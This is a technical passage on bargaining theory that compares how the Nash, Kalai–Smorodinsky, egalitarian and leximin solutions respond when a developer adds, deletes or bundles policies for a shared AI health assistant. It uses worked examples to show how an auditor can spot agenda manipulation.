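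A developer who edits the menu repeatedly cannot lower the winner's Nash product, as long as the current winner always stays available and the fallback stays fixed. The edits therefore cannot lead to a policy that every group likes less, since that policy would have a smaller product. By contrast, a chair who controls a series of majority votes can lead three groups from policy W to a policy that all of them like less. If the edits start from c and group 1 never gets more than 10, group 2 cannot fall below 4.9, because the product must stay at 49 or above (own derivation).

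IIA alone does not rule out cycles in how a rule ranks outcomes. Peters and Wakker construct an efficient rule for two parties that satisfies IIA but ranks (9,1) above (4,8), (4,8) above (8,4), (8,4) above (1,9), and (1,9) above (9,1). They also show that a mild continuity condition excludes such cycles when there are two parties. The Nash solution has no cycles because it ranks outcomes by a single number.

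### Menus without lotteries

If the developer must ship one policy and may not randomize, e beats c by a Nash product of 50 to 49. Group 2's utility drops from 7 to 5, a change that a lottery would soften. The outcome also becomes much more sensitive to measurement error. The assistant's behavior switches if group 2's measured value for e falls from 5 to below 4.9, and a survey of users could easily be off by more than 0.1.

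Nash's proof does not cover this case, because its second step mixes policies. In *Nash bargaining theory when the number of alternatives can be finite*, Mariotti (1998) characterizes the Nash solution for classes of problems that include, or contain only, finite menus. In *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, Xu and Yoshihara (2004) assume free disposal but not convexity, and prove that a rule maximizes the Nash product if and only if it satisfies efficiency, symmetry, scale invariance and IIA.

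Since several policies may now tie, IIA has to apply to sets of winners. In the usual version, if the menu shrinks and at least one old winner remains, the new winners are exactly the old winners that remain. Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, attributes this version to a 1959 paper by Kenneth Arrow. It is different from Arrow's better-known condition on voting.

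Comparing c and e shows how the argument works without lotteries (own numbers). An imaginary, slightly better version of c, worth (7, 7.14), would have the same product as e, 50. Multiplying group 2's utilities by 1.4 makes e worth (10, 7) and the imaginary policy worth (7, 10), so the two are mirror images. If one of them wins, symmetry requires the other to win too, and efficiency excludes everything else, so they tie. By scale invariance, they also tie on the original scale. With free disposal, replacing the imaginary policy with the real c only removes points from the feasible set. Policy e remains feasible and the imaginary policy does not, so by IIA e is the only winner.

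Someone who rejects IIA may still have to accept that e beats c. Xu and Yoshihara (2020) report in their survey, *Nonconvex Bargaining Problems*, that Mariotti derived the Nash solution in 1999 without IIA, using scale invariance and a condition called Suppes–Sen proofness. Roughly, this condition says that a policy cannot win if some other policy is better than its mirror image, in which the two groups' utilities are swapped. After group 2's utilities are multiplied by 1.4, which scale invariance allows, c is worth (7, 9.8) and e is worth (10, 7). The mirror image of c is (9.8, 7), and e is better than that for one group and no worse for the other, so c loses (own calculation).

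Without lotteries, deleting a loser still changes nothing, and an added policy that changes the set of winners must still be a winner itself. But the guarantee of half the largest gain no longer holds. Suppose the developer withholds c and e and lists a, b and a policy worth (10, 0.1). With lotteries, the outcome would be about (5.05, 5), close to a coin toss. Without them, a and b have products of zero, so the new policy wins with a product of 1, and group 2 gets 0.1 (own calculation). Banning lotteries therefore makes suppressing a good compromise far more valuable to the developer.

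### Breaking ties

Xu and Yoshihara give the example of a menu of three policies worth (3,12), (6,6) and (9,4). Each has a product of 36, so the policies tie under the Nash solution without lotteries. Xu and Yoshihara discuss a tie-breaking rule that divides each group's payoff by its best result on the menu, then picks the tied policy whose smaller fraction is largest. The best results here are 9 and 12. The smaller fraction is 1/3 for (3,12), 1/2 for (6,6) and 1/3 for (9,4), so the rule picks (6,6).

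This seems fair, but as they note, the rule generally violates IIA. A developer can exploit that by adding a decoy policy worth (24,0), which cannot win because its product is zero. Group 1's best result is now 24, and (6,6) gives it only a quarter of that. The smaller fraction for (9,4) is still 1/3, so the tie-break now selects (9,4) (own calculation).

Qin, Tan and Wong (2023), in *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, identify the rules that satisfy Nash's axioms and always select a single policy from non-convex menus. Such a rule maximizes a weighted Nash product, then applies a second set of weights to the policies that tie, and so on until one is left. If there are two groups with equal weights in the first round, the tied policies all have the same u₁ × u₂. Any new weighting then selects the one that the more heavily weighted group likes best, and the rule must favor the same group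 every time (own derivation). From the menu (3,12), (6,6) and (9,4), it selects either (3,12) or (9,4), never (6,6). Exact ties would be rare if utilities were measured finely, but they are likely when users rate policies on a ten-point scale. When ties occur, a developer who may not randomize has to accept a tie-break that always favors one group, or one whose result can change when losing policies are added or deleted.

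## How does the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome move when policies are added or deleted?

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides each group's gain by the largest gain the menu allows that group, so a policy that nobody will adopt can still change the outcome if it is some group's favorite. But the kind of addition that hurt group 2 under the Nash solution cannot hurt a group here.

### The objection to Nash

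Adding e, worth (10,5), to the menu of a, b and c cut group 2's utility under the Nash solution from 7 to 5.83, even though the addition only improved what was possible for group 2. If group 1 got 8.5, the most group 2 could get rose from 3.5, with an even lottery between a and c, to 6, with an even lottery between c and e. If group 1 got 10, which was group 1's maximum both before and after, the most group 2 could get rose from 0 to 5 (own calculations). Kalai and Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that the Nash solution can make a group lose from this kind of expansion.

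Their remedy is individual monotonicity. Let S be the feasible set before a change and T the feasible set after it, with the same fallback. Write m₁ for group 1's best attainable utility and g(u₁) for the most group 2 can get when group 1 gets u₁. For group 2, the axiom requires that

if m₁ is the same in S and T, and g(u₁) is at least as large in T as in S for every u₁ feasible in both, then group 2 gets at least as much in T as in S.

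The condition for group 1 is the same with the groups exchanged. Adding policies to a menu never lowers g, so under this axiom an addition can hurt group 2 only if it raises group 1's best attainable utility (own derivation). Policy e doesn't raise it, because group 1 could already get 10 from a. The ideal point stays at (10,10) and no lottery involving e gives both groups more than 7, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome stays at c.

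For two groups, replacing Nash's IIA with this axiom uniquely determines the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. The formula predates this result. Roth (1979), in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, credits it to Howard Raiffa, who proposed it in 1953 as a rule for an impartial arbiter, and notes that H. W. Crott arrived at it in 1971 from experimental results. Roth adds that the two-group theorem needs only a weaker axiom, restricted monotonicity, under which neither group loses if the feasible set grows and the ideal point does not change.

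### Deleting a losing policy

Suppose the developer removes policy a from the menu of a, b and c. Policy a had no chance of adoption, because the solution chose c with certainty. But removing it lowers the most group 1 can get from 10 to 7, so the ideal point moves from (10,10) to (7,10). Policy c now gives group 1 100% of its best payoff and group 2 only 70%. The solution equalizes these fractions with a lottery that picks c with probability 10/13 and b with probability 3/13. This gives each group about 77% of its best, or expected payoffs of about (5.38, 7.69) (own calculation).

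The proof of the theorem shows why someone who accepts the axioms has to accept this result (own numbers).

1. Divide group 1's utilities by 7 and group 2's by 10, so that each group's best is 1. Policy b becomes (0,1) and c becomes (1, 0.7). The highest feasible point with equal coordinates is (0.77, 0.77).
2. Take the kite with corners (0,0), (1,0), (0.77, 0.77) and (0,1). It is symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency make (0.77, 0.77) its outcome.
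3. With free disposal, the kite lies inside the real feasible set and has the same ideal point. Add the missing points. By restricted monotonicity, neither group can fall below 0.77.
4. No feasible point gives one group more than 0.77 without giving the other less, so (0.77, 0.77) is the outcome of the real problem. Undoing the rescaling gives (5.38, 7.69).

Unlike Nash's proof, this one never asks whether the outcome should survive a deletion.

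Deleting policy a hurts group 1, so a developer who sides with group 1 would delete policy b instead. The table compares several menus under the two solutions, with lotteries allowed (own calculations).

| Menu | Nash outcome | Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| b, c | (7, 7) | (5.38, 7.69) |
| a, c | (7, 7) | (7.69, 5.38) |
| c | (7, 7) | (7, 7) |
| a, b, c, e | (8.75, 5.83) | (7, 7) |
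| a, b, e | (10, 5) | (6.67, 6.67) |

The last row is a point in favor of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Under the Nash solution, a developer with e on the menu could benefit group 1 by withholding c. Under Kalai–Smorodinsky, both groups lose a third of a unit if c is withheld. Whenever the ideal point stays fixed, the old and new outcomes lie on the same line from the fallback, so both groups gain or both lose, in the same proportion (own derivation). With two groups and lotteries, the groups' interests can therefore conflict over a menu change only if it moves the ideal point.

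If the old outcome is still feasible after a deletion, group 2 keeps at least half of its old gain (own derivation). *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* notes that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, like the Nash solution, gives each group at least half of its largest possible gain. Group 2's largest possible gain after such a deletion is at least its old gain. In the running example, group 2's gain cannot fall from 7 to less than 3.5 in a single round of deletions that leaves c available.

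### Policies listed for show

Restoring policy a to the menu of b and c reverses the first deletion and raises Group 1's utility from 5.38 to 7, although a again has no chance of adoption. An extreme policy can therefore help the group that likes it just by being on the menu, and a developer can invent policies more extreme than a.

Suppose the menu contains a, b, c and e, and the developer adds an assistant that writes complete treatment plans with doses. Group 2 values this assistant at 0. The table varies group 1's value for it (own calculations).

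| Group 1's value for the extreme policy | Chance of e | Chance of the extreme policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | (7, 7) |
| 12 | 26% | 0 | (7.78, 6.48) |
| 14 | 48% | 0 | (8.45, 6.03) |
| 17.5 | 81% | 0 | (9.42, 5.38) |

The extreme policy is never part of the chosen lottery in these cases. It raises group 1's best possible payoff, so c gives group 1 a smaller fraction of that best, and the solution compensates by shifting weight from c to e. The Nash outcome is (8.75, 5.83) in every row. If group 1 valued the extreme policy at more than 17.5, the policy would receive positive probability under either solution. Group 2 is guaranteed at least 5 as long as b is listed.

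The developer does even better by combining the two moves. With b deleted and the treatment-plan policy listed at 14, the ideal point is (14,7). Policy e then gives each group about 71% of its best and wins outright, at (10,5). The developer has moved group 2 from 7 to 5 by deleting one policy and adding another, neither of which anyone was going to adopt. A rule that protects only winning policies from deletion would not have prevented this.

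A group's best counts only outcomes that leave the other group at or above its fallback, but this rule protects only weakly against extreme policies when lotteries are allowed. Suppose the developer adds to a, b, c and e a policy worth (20, −10), which group 2 considers much worse than silence. A lottery with a one-third chance of this policy and a two-thirds chance of e gives (13.33, 0), which leaves group 2 at its fallback. Group 1's best is therefore 13.33, and the outcome moves from (7,7) to about (8.24, 6.18), although the new outcome again gives the added policy zero probability (own calculations). To prevent this shift, an auditor would have to remove the harmful policy from the menu before anyone forms lotteries.

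Trained models raise the same issue. In the setting of Han and colleagues, the ideal point is the lowest error each group could get from any predictor in the class the developer allows. In their example, a model predicts income in North Dakota from age alone. Non-white workers have about ten times as much to gain over the crude baseline as white workers, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each group 57% of its possible improvement. Widening the class to include a predictor tailored to one group would raise that group's possible improvement, and with it the group's claim on the shared model, even if nobody meant to deploy the tailored predictor (own derivation).

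### The independence that remains

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does satisfy a restricted form of Nash's axiom, which Roth introduced in 1977. Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, calls it "IIA other than Ideal Point". Let T be the larger feasible set, S the smaller one inside it, and f(T) and f(S) their outcomes under the same fallback. The axiom requires that

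if f(T) is in S, and S and T have the same ideal point, then f(S) = f(T).

If the developer deletes either a or e from the menu of a, b, c and e, the outcome stays the same, because the other policy still gives group 1 a utility of 10. Deleting both lowers group 1's highest available utility to 7 and moves the outcome to (5.38, 7.69). To find out whether deleting a losing policy mattered, an auditor only needs to check whether it changed any group's highest available utility.

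Juan Dubra's 2001 version also keeps the outcome fixed when the ideal point shrinks by the same proportion for every group. This explains the fourth row of the table of menus, where striking both a and b leaves c in place, although striking either alone moves the outcome. Striking both takes the ideal point from (10,10) to (7,7). Driesen's defense of the condition draws on an argument by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa that what people can hope for affects what they will settle for. If both sides' hopes shrink by the same proportion, neither gains an advantage.

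Independence of this kind can also partly replace the monotonicity axiom. In *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity*, Rachmilevitch (2010) derives the solution without individual monotonicity, using a restricted IIA and an axiom about changes in the fallback.

### Solutions in between

No efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant solution for two groups can satisfy both Nash's IIA and individual monotonicity, but such a solution could respond less strongly to deletions than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Suppose a solution agrees with Kalai–Smorodinsky on some problem, and the feasible set then shrinks without losing the agreed outcome. IIA would leave the outcome where it was, while Kalai–Smorodinsky may move it. *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* defines the solution as "at least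 as independent" as Kalai–Smorodinsky if its new outcome always lies between the original outcome and the new Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

In the running example, all the solutions choose c at first. After the developer removes a, such a solution must choose a point on the line from (7,7) to (5.38, 7.69). Group 1 therefore gets at least 5.38 and group 2 at least 7. Each of these minimums is the smaller of that group's Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky payoffs. The paper proves that this guarantee holds in every two-group problem, provided the solution ignores outcomes below the fallback and picks the midpoint in triangular problems like the menu of a and b.

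One solution from the paper satisfies the guarantee by construction. When the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky outcomes differ, it takes the smaller of each group's two payoffs as that group's new fallback and reapplies the Kalai–Smorodinsky formula from there. After a is deleted, the new fallback is (5.38, 7) and the outcome is about (6.19, 7.35) (own calculation), so the deletion still moves the result, but only half as far as it moves the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome.

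The reverse comparison, which asks whether a solution is at least as monotonic as Nash's, fails for a reason the paper explains. When the feasible set with corners (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (2,0) is enlarged to the full rectangle up to (2,1), group 1's payoff rises from 1 to 2 under the Nash solution but only from 4/3 to 2 under Kalai–Smorodinsky. Kalai–Smorodinsky would therefore count as less monotonic than Nash, even though it satisfies monotonicity and Nash violates it.

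### Menus without lotteries

If the developer must ship a single policy, the natural extension measures what each group gets as a fraction of its best and picks the policy whose smaller fraction is largest. With a, b, c and e on the menu, c wins because it gives each group 70% of its best, while e gives group 2 only 50%. If the developer deletes b, group 2's best falls to 7, and e now gives it 5/7 of that, or 71%. Policy c still gives group 1 only 70%, so e wins. Deleting a policy that had not been chosen therefore lowers group 2's payoff from 7 to 5 (own calculation). Some deletions that change the outcome when policies can be mixed have no effect here. For example, deleting a from a menu of a, b and c leaves c in place, because b gives group 1 nothing and the developer can't mix b with c.

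Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002), in *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, show which axioms single out this extension for finite menus. The original monotonicity axiom is not among them, and an example in a Japanese version of the work, 長久 and 田中 (2002), *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化*, shows why. The menu offers (3,0), (0,3) and (1,2), with the fallback at (0,0). The third policy wins because it gives each group at least a third of its best. If a policy worth (1.5, 1.5) is added, it wins because it gives both groups half of their best. The second group then falls from 2 to 1.5, although the ideal point is still (3,3).

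Without lotteries, the groups' interests can diverge even when the ideal point is fixed. A developer who sides with the second group would leave the even-handed policy off the list. This is also true in the running example. If the developer withholds c from a, b, c and e, policy e is chosen and group 1 gets 10, as under the Nash solution (own calculation). With lotteries, group 1 lost a third of a unit from the same omission.

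The replacement axiom in the Japanese version requires less. There may be several winning policies, so the axiom concerns the lowest utility each group receives from any of them. Suppose the menu grows while the ideal point stays fixed. If some available policy gives every group more than its previous minimum, then every group's minimum must rise. The policy worth (1.5, 1.5) gives the second group less than the 2 it had, so the axiom does not apply. Together with continuity, Roth's restricted independence, symmetry and scale invariance, this axiom determines the extension uniquely.

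The extension can select a dominated policy. Suppose the menu also contains a version of c worth (7,8). With the ideal point at (10,10), its smaller fraction is 70%, the same as for c, so the two tie and the developer could ship either, even though the new version is better for group 2 and no worse for group 1 (own example). Discarding the dominated winners makes the rule discontinuous, and the Japanese version proves that no rule satisfies both efficiency and all five axioms.

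Nakamura places this extension and the Nash solution in one family, for menus where groups may discard utility but lotteries need not be available. The key axiom, weak IIA, applies Nash's condition only when the groups' best attainable utilities are equal to one another, both before and after the deletion. Combined with scale invariance, it covers the same cases as Dubra's condition, where the ideal point shrinks in proportion (own derivation). Nakamura proves that a solution satisfies weak IIA, scale invariance, equal treatment of the groups, continuity and a mild form of efficiency if and only if it ranks policies by a certain two-stage formula.

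The formula scores a policy as an arbitrator might after consulting cautious experts. Each expert divides each group's utility by the highest utility that group could attain, then computes the weighted Nash product of these fractions for every way of weighting the groups. The expert multiplies each product by a factor that is larger for less reasonable weightings and reports the lowest result. The arbitrator uses the highest report as the policy's score. If the only expert accepts only equal weights, the result is the Nash solution. If the only expert finds all weightings equally reasonable, the lowest product puts all the weight on the group with the smaller fraction, and the result is Kalai–Smorodinsky.

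An expert who accepts any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 gives a solution in between. On the menu of a, b, c and e, policy c scores 0.70 and e scores 0.62, so c wins. If the developer deletes b, c scores 0.78 and e scores 0.79, so e wins (own calculation). This compromise can therefore be manipulated in the same way as Kalai–Smorodinsky. In every member of the family, a deletion can change how two remaining policies compare only by changing the ideal point. The Nash solution is immune to this because dividing by the best attainable utilities scales every policy's product by the same factor, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

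### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, the rule of going as far as possible along the line from the fallback to the ideal point can fail. Suppose three groups share an assistant, the fallback is worth 0 to each, and the menu has two policies worth (0,10,10) and (10,0,10). The ideal point is (10,10,10), but every lottery between the two policies gives the third group 10 and the other two groups 10 between them. The only feasible point on the line is the fallback, so the rule returns no agreement. This is Roth's example with the payoffs multiplied by ten. With free disposal, the rule returns (5,5,5), which discards half of the third group's benefit without helping the other two (own calculation).

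Haruo Imai proposed the usual repair in 1983. His lexicographic rule maximizes the smallest fraction first, then the next smallest, and so on. Here it selects a fair coin toss between the policies, which yields (5,5,10). Driesen extends the rule to groups with unequal weights, and Han and colleagues use Imai's version for prediction models that serve more than two groups.

The repair restores efficiency but violates monotonicity. Suppose the developer adds a third policy that gives the groups payoffs of (10,10,0). The menu is now symmetric, so any efficient and symmetric solution must give each group 6.67. The third group falls from 10 to 6.67, even though the most each group could get was already 10 before the addition. This example is the core of Roth's impossibility proof for three or more groups, which needs only restricted monotonicity and does not use scale invariance.

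Imai's solution satisfies a narrower version of individual monotonicity. As Driesen states it, the axiom protects a group from an expansion only if the other groups' joint possibilities stay the same. The third policy changes those possibilities because it lets the first two groups have 10 each at once, where previously they had to share 10. A developer can therefore weaken the third group without changing any group's best attainable utility, by listing a policy that suits the other two. This works only if the lottery gives the new policy a positive probability. For a fixed ideal point, Imai's solution ranks outcomes in a fixed order, so adding or deleting a policy that has no chance of adoption changes nothing unless it changes some group's best attainable utility (own derivation).

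## How does the egalitarian outcome move when policies are added or deleted?

The egalitarian solution gives every group the same gain over the fallback, so changing the menu cannot make one group better off and another worse off. A developer can still use the menu to make every group worse off, and the solution sometimes misses policies that would benefit some groups without harming any others.

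### All groups gain or lose together

The axiom behind the solution is strong monotonicity. Let S be the feasible set before a change and T the feasible set after it, with the same fallback. The axiom requires that

if S is contained in T, then every group gets at least as much in T as in S.

Unlike individual monotonicity, the axiom sets no condition on the other group's best attainable utility. Han and colleagues state it for prediction models, requiring that no group's error rise when the developer widens the class of permitted models and keeps the same baseline.

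The egalitarian outcome is the highest feasible point on the 45-degree line from the fallback. Adding policies never lowers this point, and deleting policies never raises it. Any change of menu changes every group's gain by the same amount, provided that the fallback and the utility scale stay fixed. This equal change holds for any number of groups, even when the old and new menus have no policy in common (own derivation).

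In the running example, the two groups value policy a at (10,0), b at (0,10), c at (7,7) and e at (10,5). Suppose the developer also has a policy h, valued at (9,8), under which the assistant answers in detail and offers to book an appointment whenever a user describes a warning sign. The table starts from the menu of a, b and c, with lotteries allowed (own calculations).

| Change to the menu | Egalitarian outcome | Winning policy or lottery |
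|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 7) | c |
| Delete a | (7, 7) | c |
| Add e | (7, 7) | c |
| Delete c | (5, 5) | coin toss between a and b |
| Delete c and add e | (6.67, 6.67) | e with probability 2/3, otherwise b |
| Add h | (8.18, 8.18) | h with probability 10/11, otherwise b |

A developer who cares only about group 1 therefore ranks menus the same way group 2 does, and no menu is better for that developer than one listing every available policy. Deleting b and adding the assistant that writes treatment plans moved the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome to (10,5), but leaves the egalitarian outcome at c (own calculation).

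### Kalai's theorem

Kalai showed in 1977 that strong monotonicity nearly determines the solution. In Kıbrıs's version for two groups, the egalitarian solution is the only one that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry, weak efficiency and translation invariance. Translation invariance requires that adding a constant to all of a group's utilities, including its fallback, raises the group's payoff by the same constant. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) explains that Kalai's original result covers a wider family, the proportional solutions, which keep the groups' gains in a fixed ratio. Symmetry makes that ratio one to one. Kalai's article also introduced a condition on negotiating step by step.

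The menu of a, b, c and e illustrates the main part of the proof (own numbers).

1. The highest feasible point with equal gains is (7,7). Draw the square with corners (0,0), (7,0), (7,7) and (0,7). With free disposal, it lies inside the feasible set.
2. The square is symmetric, so symmetry and weak efficiency make (7,7) its outcome.
3. Enlarge the square to the real feasible set. By strong monotonicity, each group still gets at least 7.
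4. No feasible point gives one group more than 7 and the other at least 7, so the outcome is (7,7).

The fourth step fails when the point with equal gains is wasteful. Suppose the menu has a single policy, worth (7,9). The square again guarantees each group at least 7, but a rule could still choose (7,8) or (7,9) instead of (7,7). If it chose (7,8) and the developer then added a policy worth (7.5, 7.5), the four steps would apply to the new menu and give (7.5, 7.5). The addition would lower group 2's payoff by half a unit, which strong monotonicity forbids. Adding a policy closer to (7,7) rules out any other payoff above 7 for group 2 in the same way (own numbers). Anyone who accepts the axioms must therefore accept (7,7), even though it gives group 2 two units less than the policy could provide.

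Vartiainen (2012), in *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program*, gives a similar proof for any number of parties but rejects strong monotonicity as too strong. Vartiainen finds the egalitarian solution "hard to justify on behavioral grounds" because it is not scale invariant. This is a serious objection to the solution as a prediction, since negotiators who share no unit of utility cannot equalize their gains. An arbitrator choosing a rule for an AI system is not predicting a negotiation, but still needs a common unit.

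### Which changes matter

Xu and Yoshihara describe the solution using two conditions that are easier to apply to a menu. Nash's IIA concerns deletions, while expansion independence requires the old outcome to stand after an addition if that outcome is still efficient. Xu and Yoshihara defend expansion independence as a kind of solidarity, since any move away from an efficient outcome would hurt at least one party.

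Strong monotonicity and weak efficiency together imply both conditions, but the two conditions do not imply strong monotonicity. Xu and Yoshihara prove that only the egalitarian solution satisfies these two conditions together with symmetry and weak efficiency, so their theorem assumes less than Kalai's. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies weaker versions of both conditions, which apply only when the ideal point does not change.

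An auditor can test an addition directly, because a new policy changes the egalitarian outcome only if it, or some lottery that includes it, gives every group more than it gets now (own derivation). Policy h passes this test by itself. Policy e fails because shifting any probability from c to e makes group 2 worse off, and mixing in enough of b to compensate group 2 leaves group 1 below 7.

In *Redundancy of Additional Alternatives and Solutions to Bargaining Problems*, Lahiri (1989) proposed a redundancy axiom as a compromise between accepting IIA and rejecting it outright. The proportional solution satisfies the axiom, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies only a weaker version, and the Nash solution satisfies neither.

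### What the developer can still do

Because the groups gain or lose together, neither can use the menu to benefit at the other's expense, but a developer with interests of its own can still benefit at the expense of both. Suppose the developer replaces c with a version that recommends the company's paid telehealth service, and both groups value this version at 6.8. On a menu of a, b and the new version, the outcome is (6.8, 6.8). Each group loses only 0.2, and the company gains a sales channel (own example). If the developer withheld c without replacing it, each group would lose two units. That could still suit a developer who wants to avoid the expense of keeping the list of warning signs up to date.

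As with exact clones, the developer can choose among policies that the groups value equally. If both groups are indifferent between c and a version that records every health question for advertising, perhaps because nobody told them about the recording, the developer can list that version and withhold c. The outcome in utilities is still (7,7), so checking axioms about utilities cannot reveal the substitution.

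### Wasted benefits and the leximin repair

With two groups and lotteries, the egalitarian solution wastes benefits only when one group gets the most that the menu allows it. If that group could get more, the developer could mix in a little of a policy it prefers, and both groups would end up above the old outcome (own derivation). Adding h to a, b and c causes no waste because b can still raise group 2's payoff. If the developer then deletes b, group 2 can get at most 8, so the egalitarian outcome falls to (8,8), even though h gives the groups (9,8).

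With three or more parties, waste can arise even if nobody has reached their best result. *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution* (2018) gives an example in which each of three parties could get 1 from its favorite option, while two compromises are worth (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.6). The Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions coincide here because the parties' largest gains are equal. Both pick (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), even though the third party could have had 0.7 without leaving the others worse off.

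The usual fix is leximin, which works like Imai's rule but on raw gains, maximizing the smallest gain first and then the next smallest. Leximin picks (0.6, 0.6, 0.7) in the example and is always Pareto efficient, but it is not strongly monotonic. Suppose the menu offers (5,5) and (5,9). Both have a smallest gain of 5, so leximin picks (5,9). If the developer adds a policy worth (6,6), leximin switches to it, and the second group's gain falls from 9 to 6. Under the plain egalitarian solution, the same addition moves the outcome from (5,5) to (6,6), and both groups gain.

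The second group's loss can be far larger than the first group's gain. If the new policy were worth only (5.1, 5.1), leximin would still choose it over (5, 9), so the second group would lose 3.9 and the first would gain 0.1. Allowing lotteries would not reduce this loss, because any chance of (5, 9) would lower the smallest gain (own calculation). Rachmilevitch uses two-party leximin as an example of a rule that violates continuity, the requirement that small changes in the feasible set have small effects.

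Leximin also lets a partisan developer gain by deleting policies from the menu. When the menu is a, b, c and h, leximin chooses the same lottery as the egalitarian solution, worth 8.18 to each group. If the developer deletes b, leximin chooses h, which raises group 1 to 9 and lowers group 2 to 8. If the developer lists only a and e, group 1 gets 10 and group 2 gets 5. The plain egalitarian solution would give (8, 8) and (5, 5) on these two menus, so group 1 would lose from both deletions (own calculations).

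Leximin still gives some protection against agenda control. It satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because its ranking of outcomes doesn't depend on the menu. The smallest gain never falls when the menu grows, so with two groups, adding a policy can hurt only the group that was ahead (own derivation). The developer can therefore still disadvantage the group that ends up behind by withholding policies that would have helped it.

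### Efficiency against strong monotonicity

No other repair can avoid the problem, because no efficient rule is strongly monotonic on every menu. Suppose one were. It would have to choose (5,9) when that is the only policy on the menu, and (9,5) when that is the only one. A menu with both policies contains each of these menus, so strong monotonicity would guarantee each group at least 9. But the two groups' payoffs add up to 14 under either policy or any lottery between them, so they can't both get 9 (own derivation).

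The argument doesn't use symmetry, so it also applies to rules that favor one group. Kıbrıs lists the serial dictatorial rule, which maximizes the first party's payoff and then the second's, as strongly monotonic. This seems to be an error, because when group 1 goes first, adding (9,5) to a menu containing only (5,9) lowers group 2's payoff from 9 to 5. The simpler dictatorial rule, which leaves everyone except the dictator at the fallback, is strongly monotonic, but the others miss out on gains that wouldn't lower the dictator's payoff.

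With two groups, an efficient rule can at least satisfy restricted monotonicity, as the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution does. Roth proved that no efficient, symmetric rule can do so with three or more groups, and Garcia-Segarra and Gines-Vilar (2015) removed the symmetry assumption in *The impossibility of Paretian monotonic solutions*.

In Roth's three-group example, adding the policy worth (10,10,0) lowers the third group's payoff from 10 to 6.67 under both leximin and Imai's rule. Under the plain egalitarian solution, the addition raises that payoff from 5 to 6.67 (own calculations). The third group does better under leximin before the addition and equally well after it, so it might reasonably prefer leximin even though leximin violates strong monotonicity.

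### When only one policy can ship

The argument about the 45-degree line does not depend on lotteries, so strong monotonicity also holds without them if free disposal is available. Rachmilevitch likewise derives the proportional solutions without assuming convexity.

However, the egalitarian solution now relies much more on free disposal. Suppose the developer withholds c, the even-handed compromise, from the menu of a, b, c and e. The best equal gains that a single policy can support are then (5,5), and reaching them means shipping e and spoiling it until group 1 has lost half its benefit. A developer is unlikely to do that, and group 2 would gain nothing from it. If the developer ships e as it is, group 1 gets 10, three more than from c (own calculation). Group 1 then benefits as much from the withholding of c as it does under the other two solutions.

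*n-Person Nonconvex Bargaining* uses extensions of Kalai's axioms to characterize "efficient proportional solutions" for problems of this kind. But the two-policy argument against combining efficiency with strong monotonicity does not depend on lotteries. Under any efficient rule that always returns a single outcome, adding a policy will sometimes hurt a group.

### Who sets the common scale

The results on common movement assume that the utility scale is fixed before anyone edits the menu. Bargaining theorists disagree about what such a scale could measure. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes two views of utility. In the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions, the numbers have no meaning beyond each party's own preferences, while in the egalitarian solution they measure something concrete, such as willingness to pay.

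In Kıbrıs's tariff example, the tariff ranges from 0 to 1, and the European Union wants it to be low. Doubling the numbers that represent the Union's payoffs nevertheless raises the egalitarian tariff from 1/2 to 2/3.

Whoever sets the scale can therefore favor a group without changing the menu. Suppose the developer of the health assistant declares that two of group 1's points equal one of group 2's. Equal gains then require group 1 to get twice as many of its original points as group 2. On the menu of a, b, c and e, the outcome moves from c to e, which is (10,5) on the original scale (own calculation).

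The common scale could itself depend on the menu if the developer gives each group's favorite policy on the list a score of 10. This seemingly neutral choice divides each group's gain by its best attainable gain, which turns the egalitarian formula into the Kalai–Smorodinsky one. Deleting a from the menu of a, b and c would then raise group 1's score for c from 7 to 10 and move the outcome against group 1, as it does under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (own derivation).

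## Can the outcome be steered through the fallback or by bundling decisions?

So far, the fallback has stayed at (0,0) whatever policies the developer listed, and the groups have settled a single question. Relaxing either assumption gives the developer new ways to favor a group. If the fallback depends on the menu, adding clones or deleting losing policies can change even the Nash outcome. If there are several questions, the developer can choose which ones the groups settle together, without changing the menu.

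### A hopeless proposal that changes the decision

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that when a person unsure which moral theory is right treats the theories as bargainers, there is no natural fallback, because the bargaining is only a metaphor. They consider several substitutes. One gives each theory the value it assigns to the option it ranks lowest on the list. Another, the random dictator, draws a theory at random, in proportion to the person's confidence in each, and adopts the option that theory ranks highest. A third is a fallback that doesn't depend on the list, such as doing nothing.

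In their example of what can go wrong, a grant-maker has four applications and is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All-species theory | Humans-only theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease that affects people and some animals | 15 | 9 |
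| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

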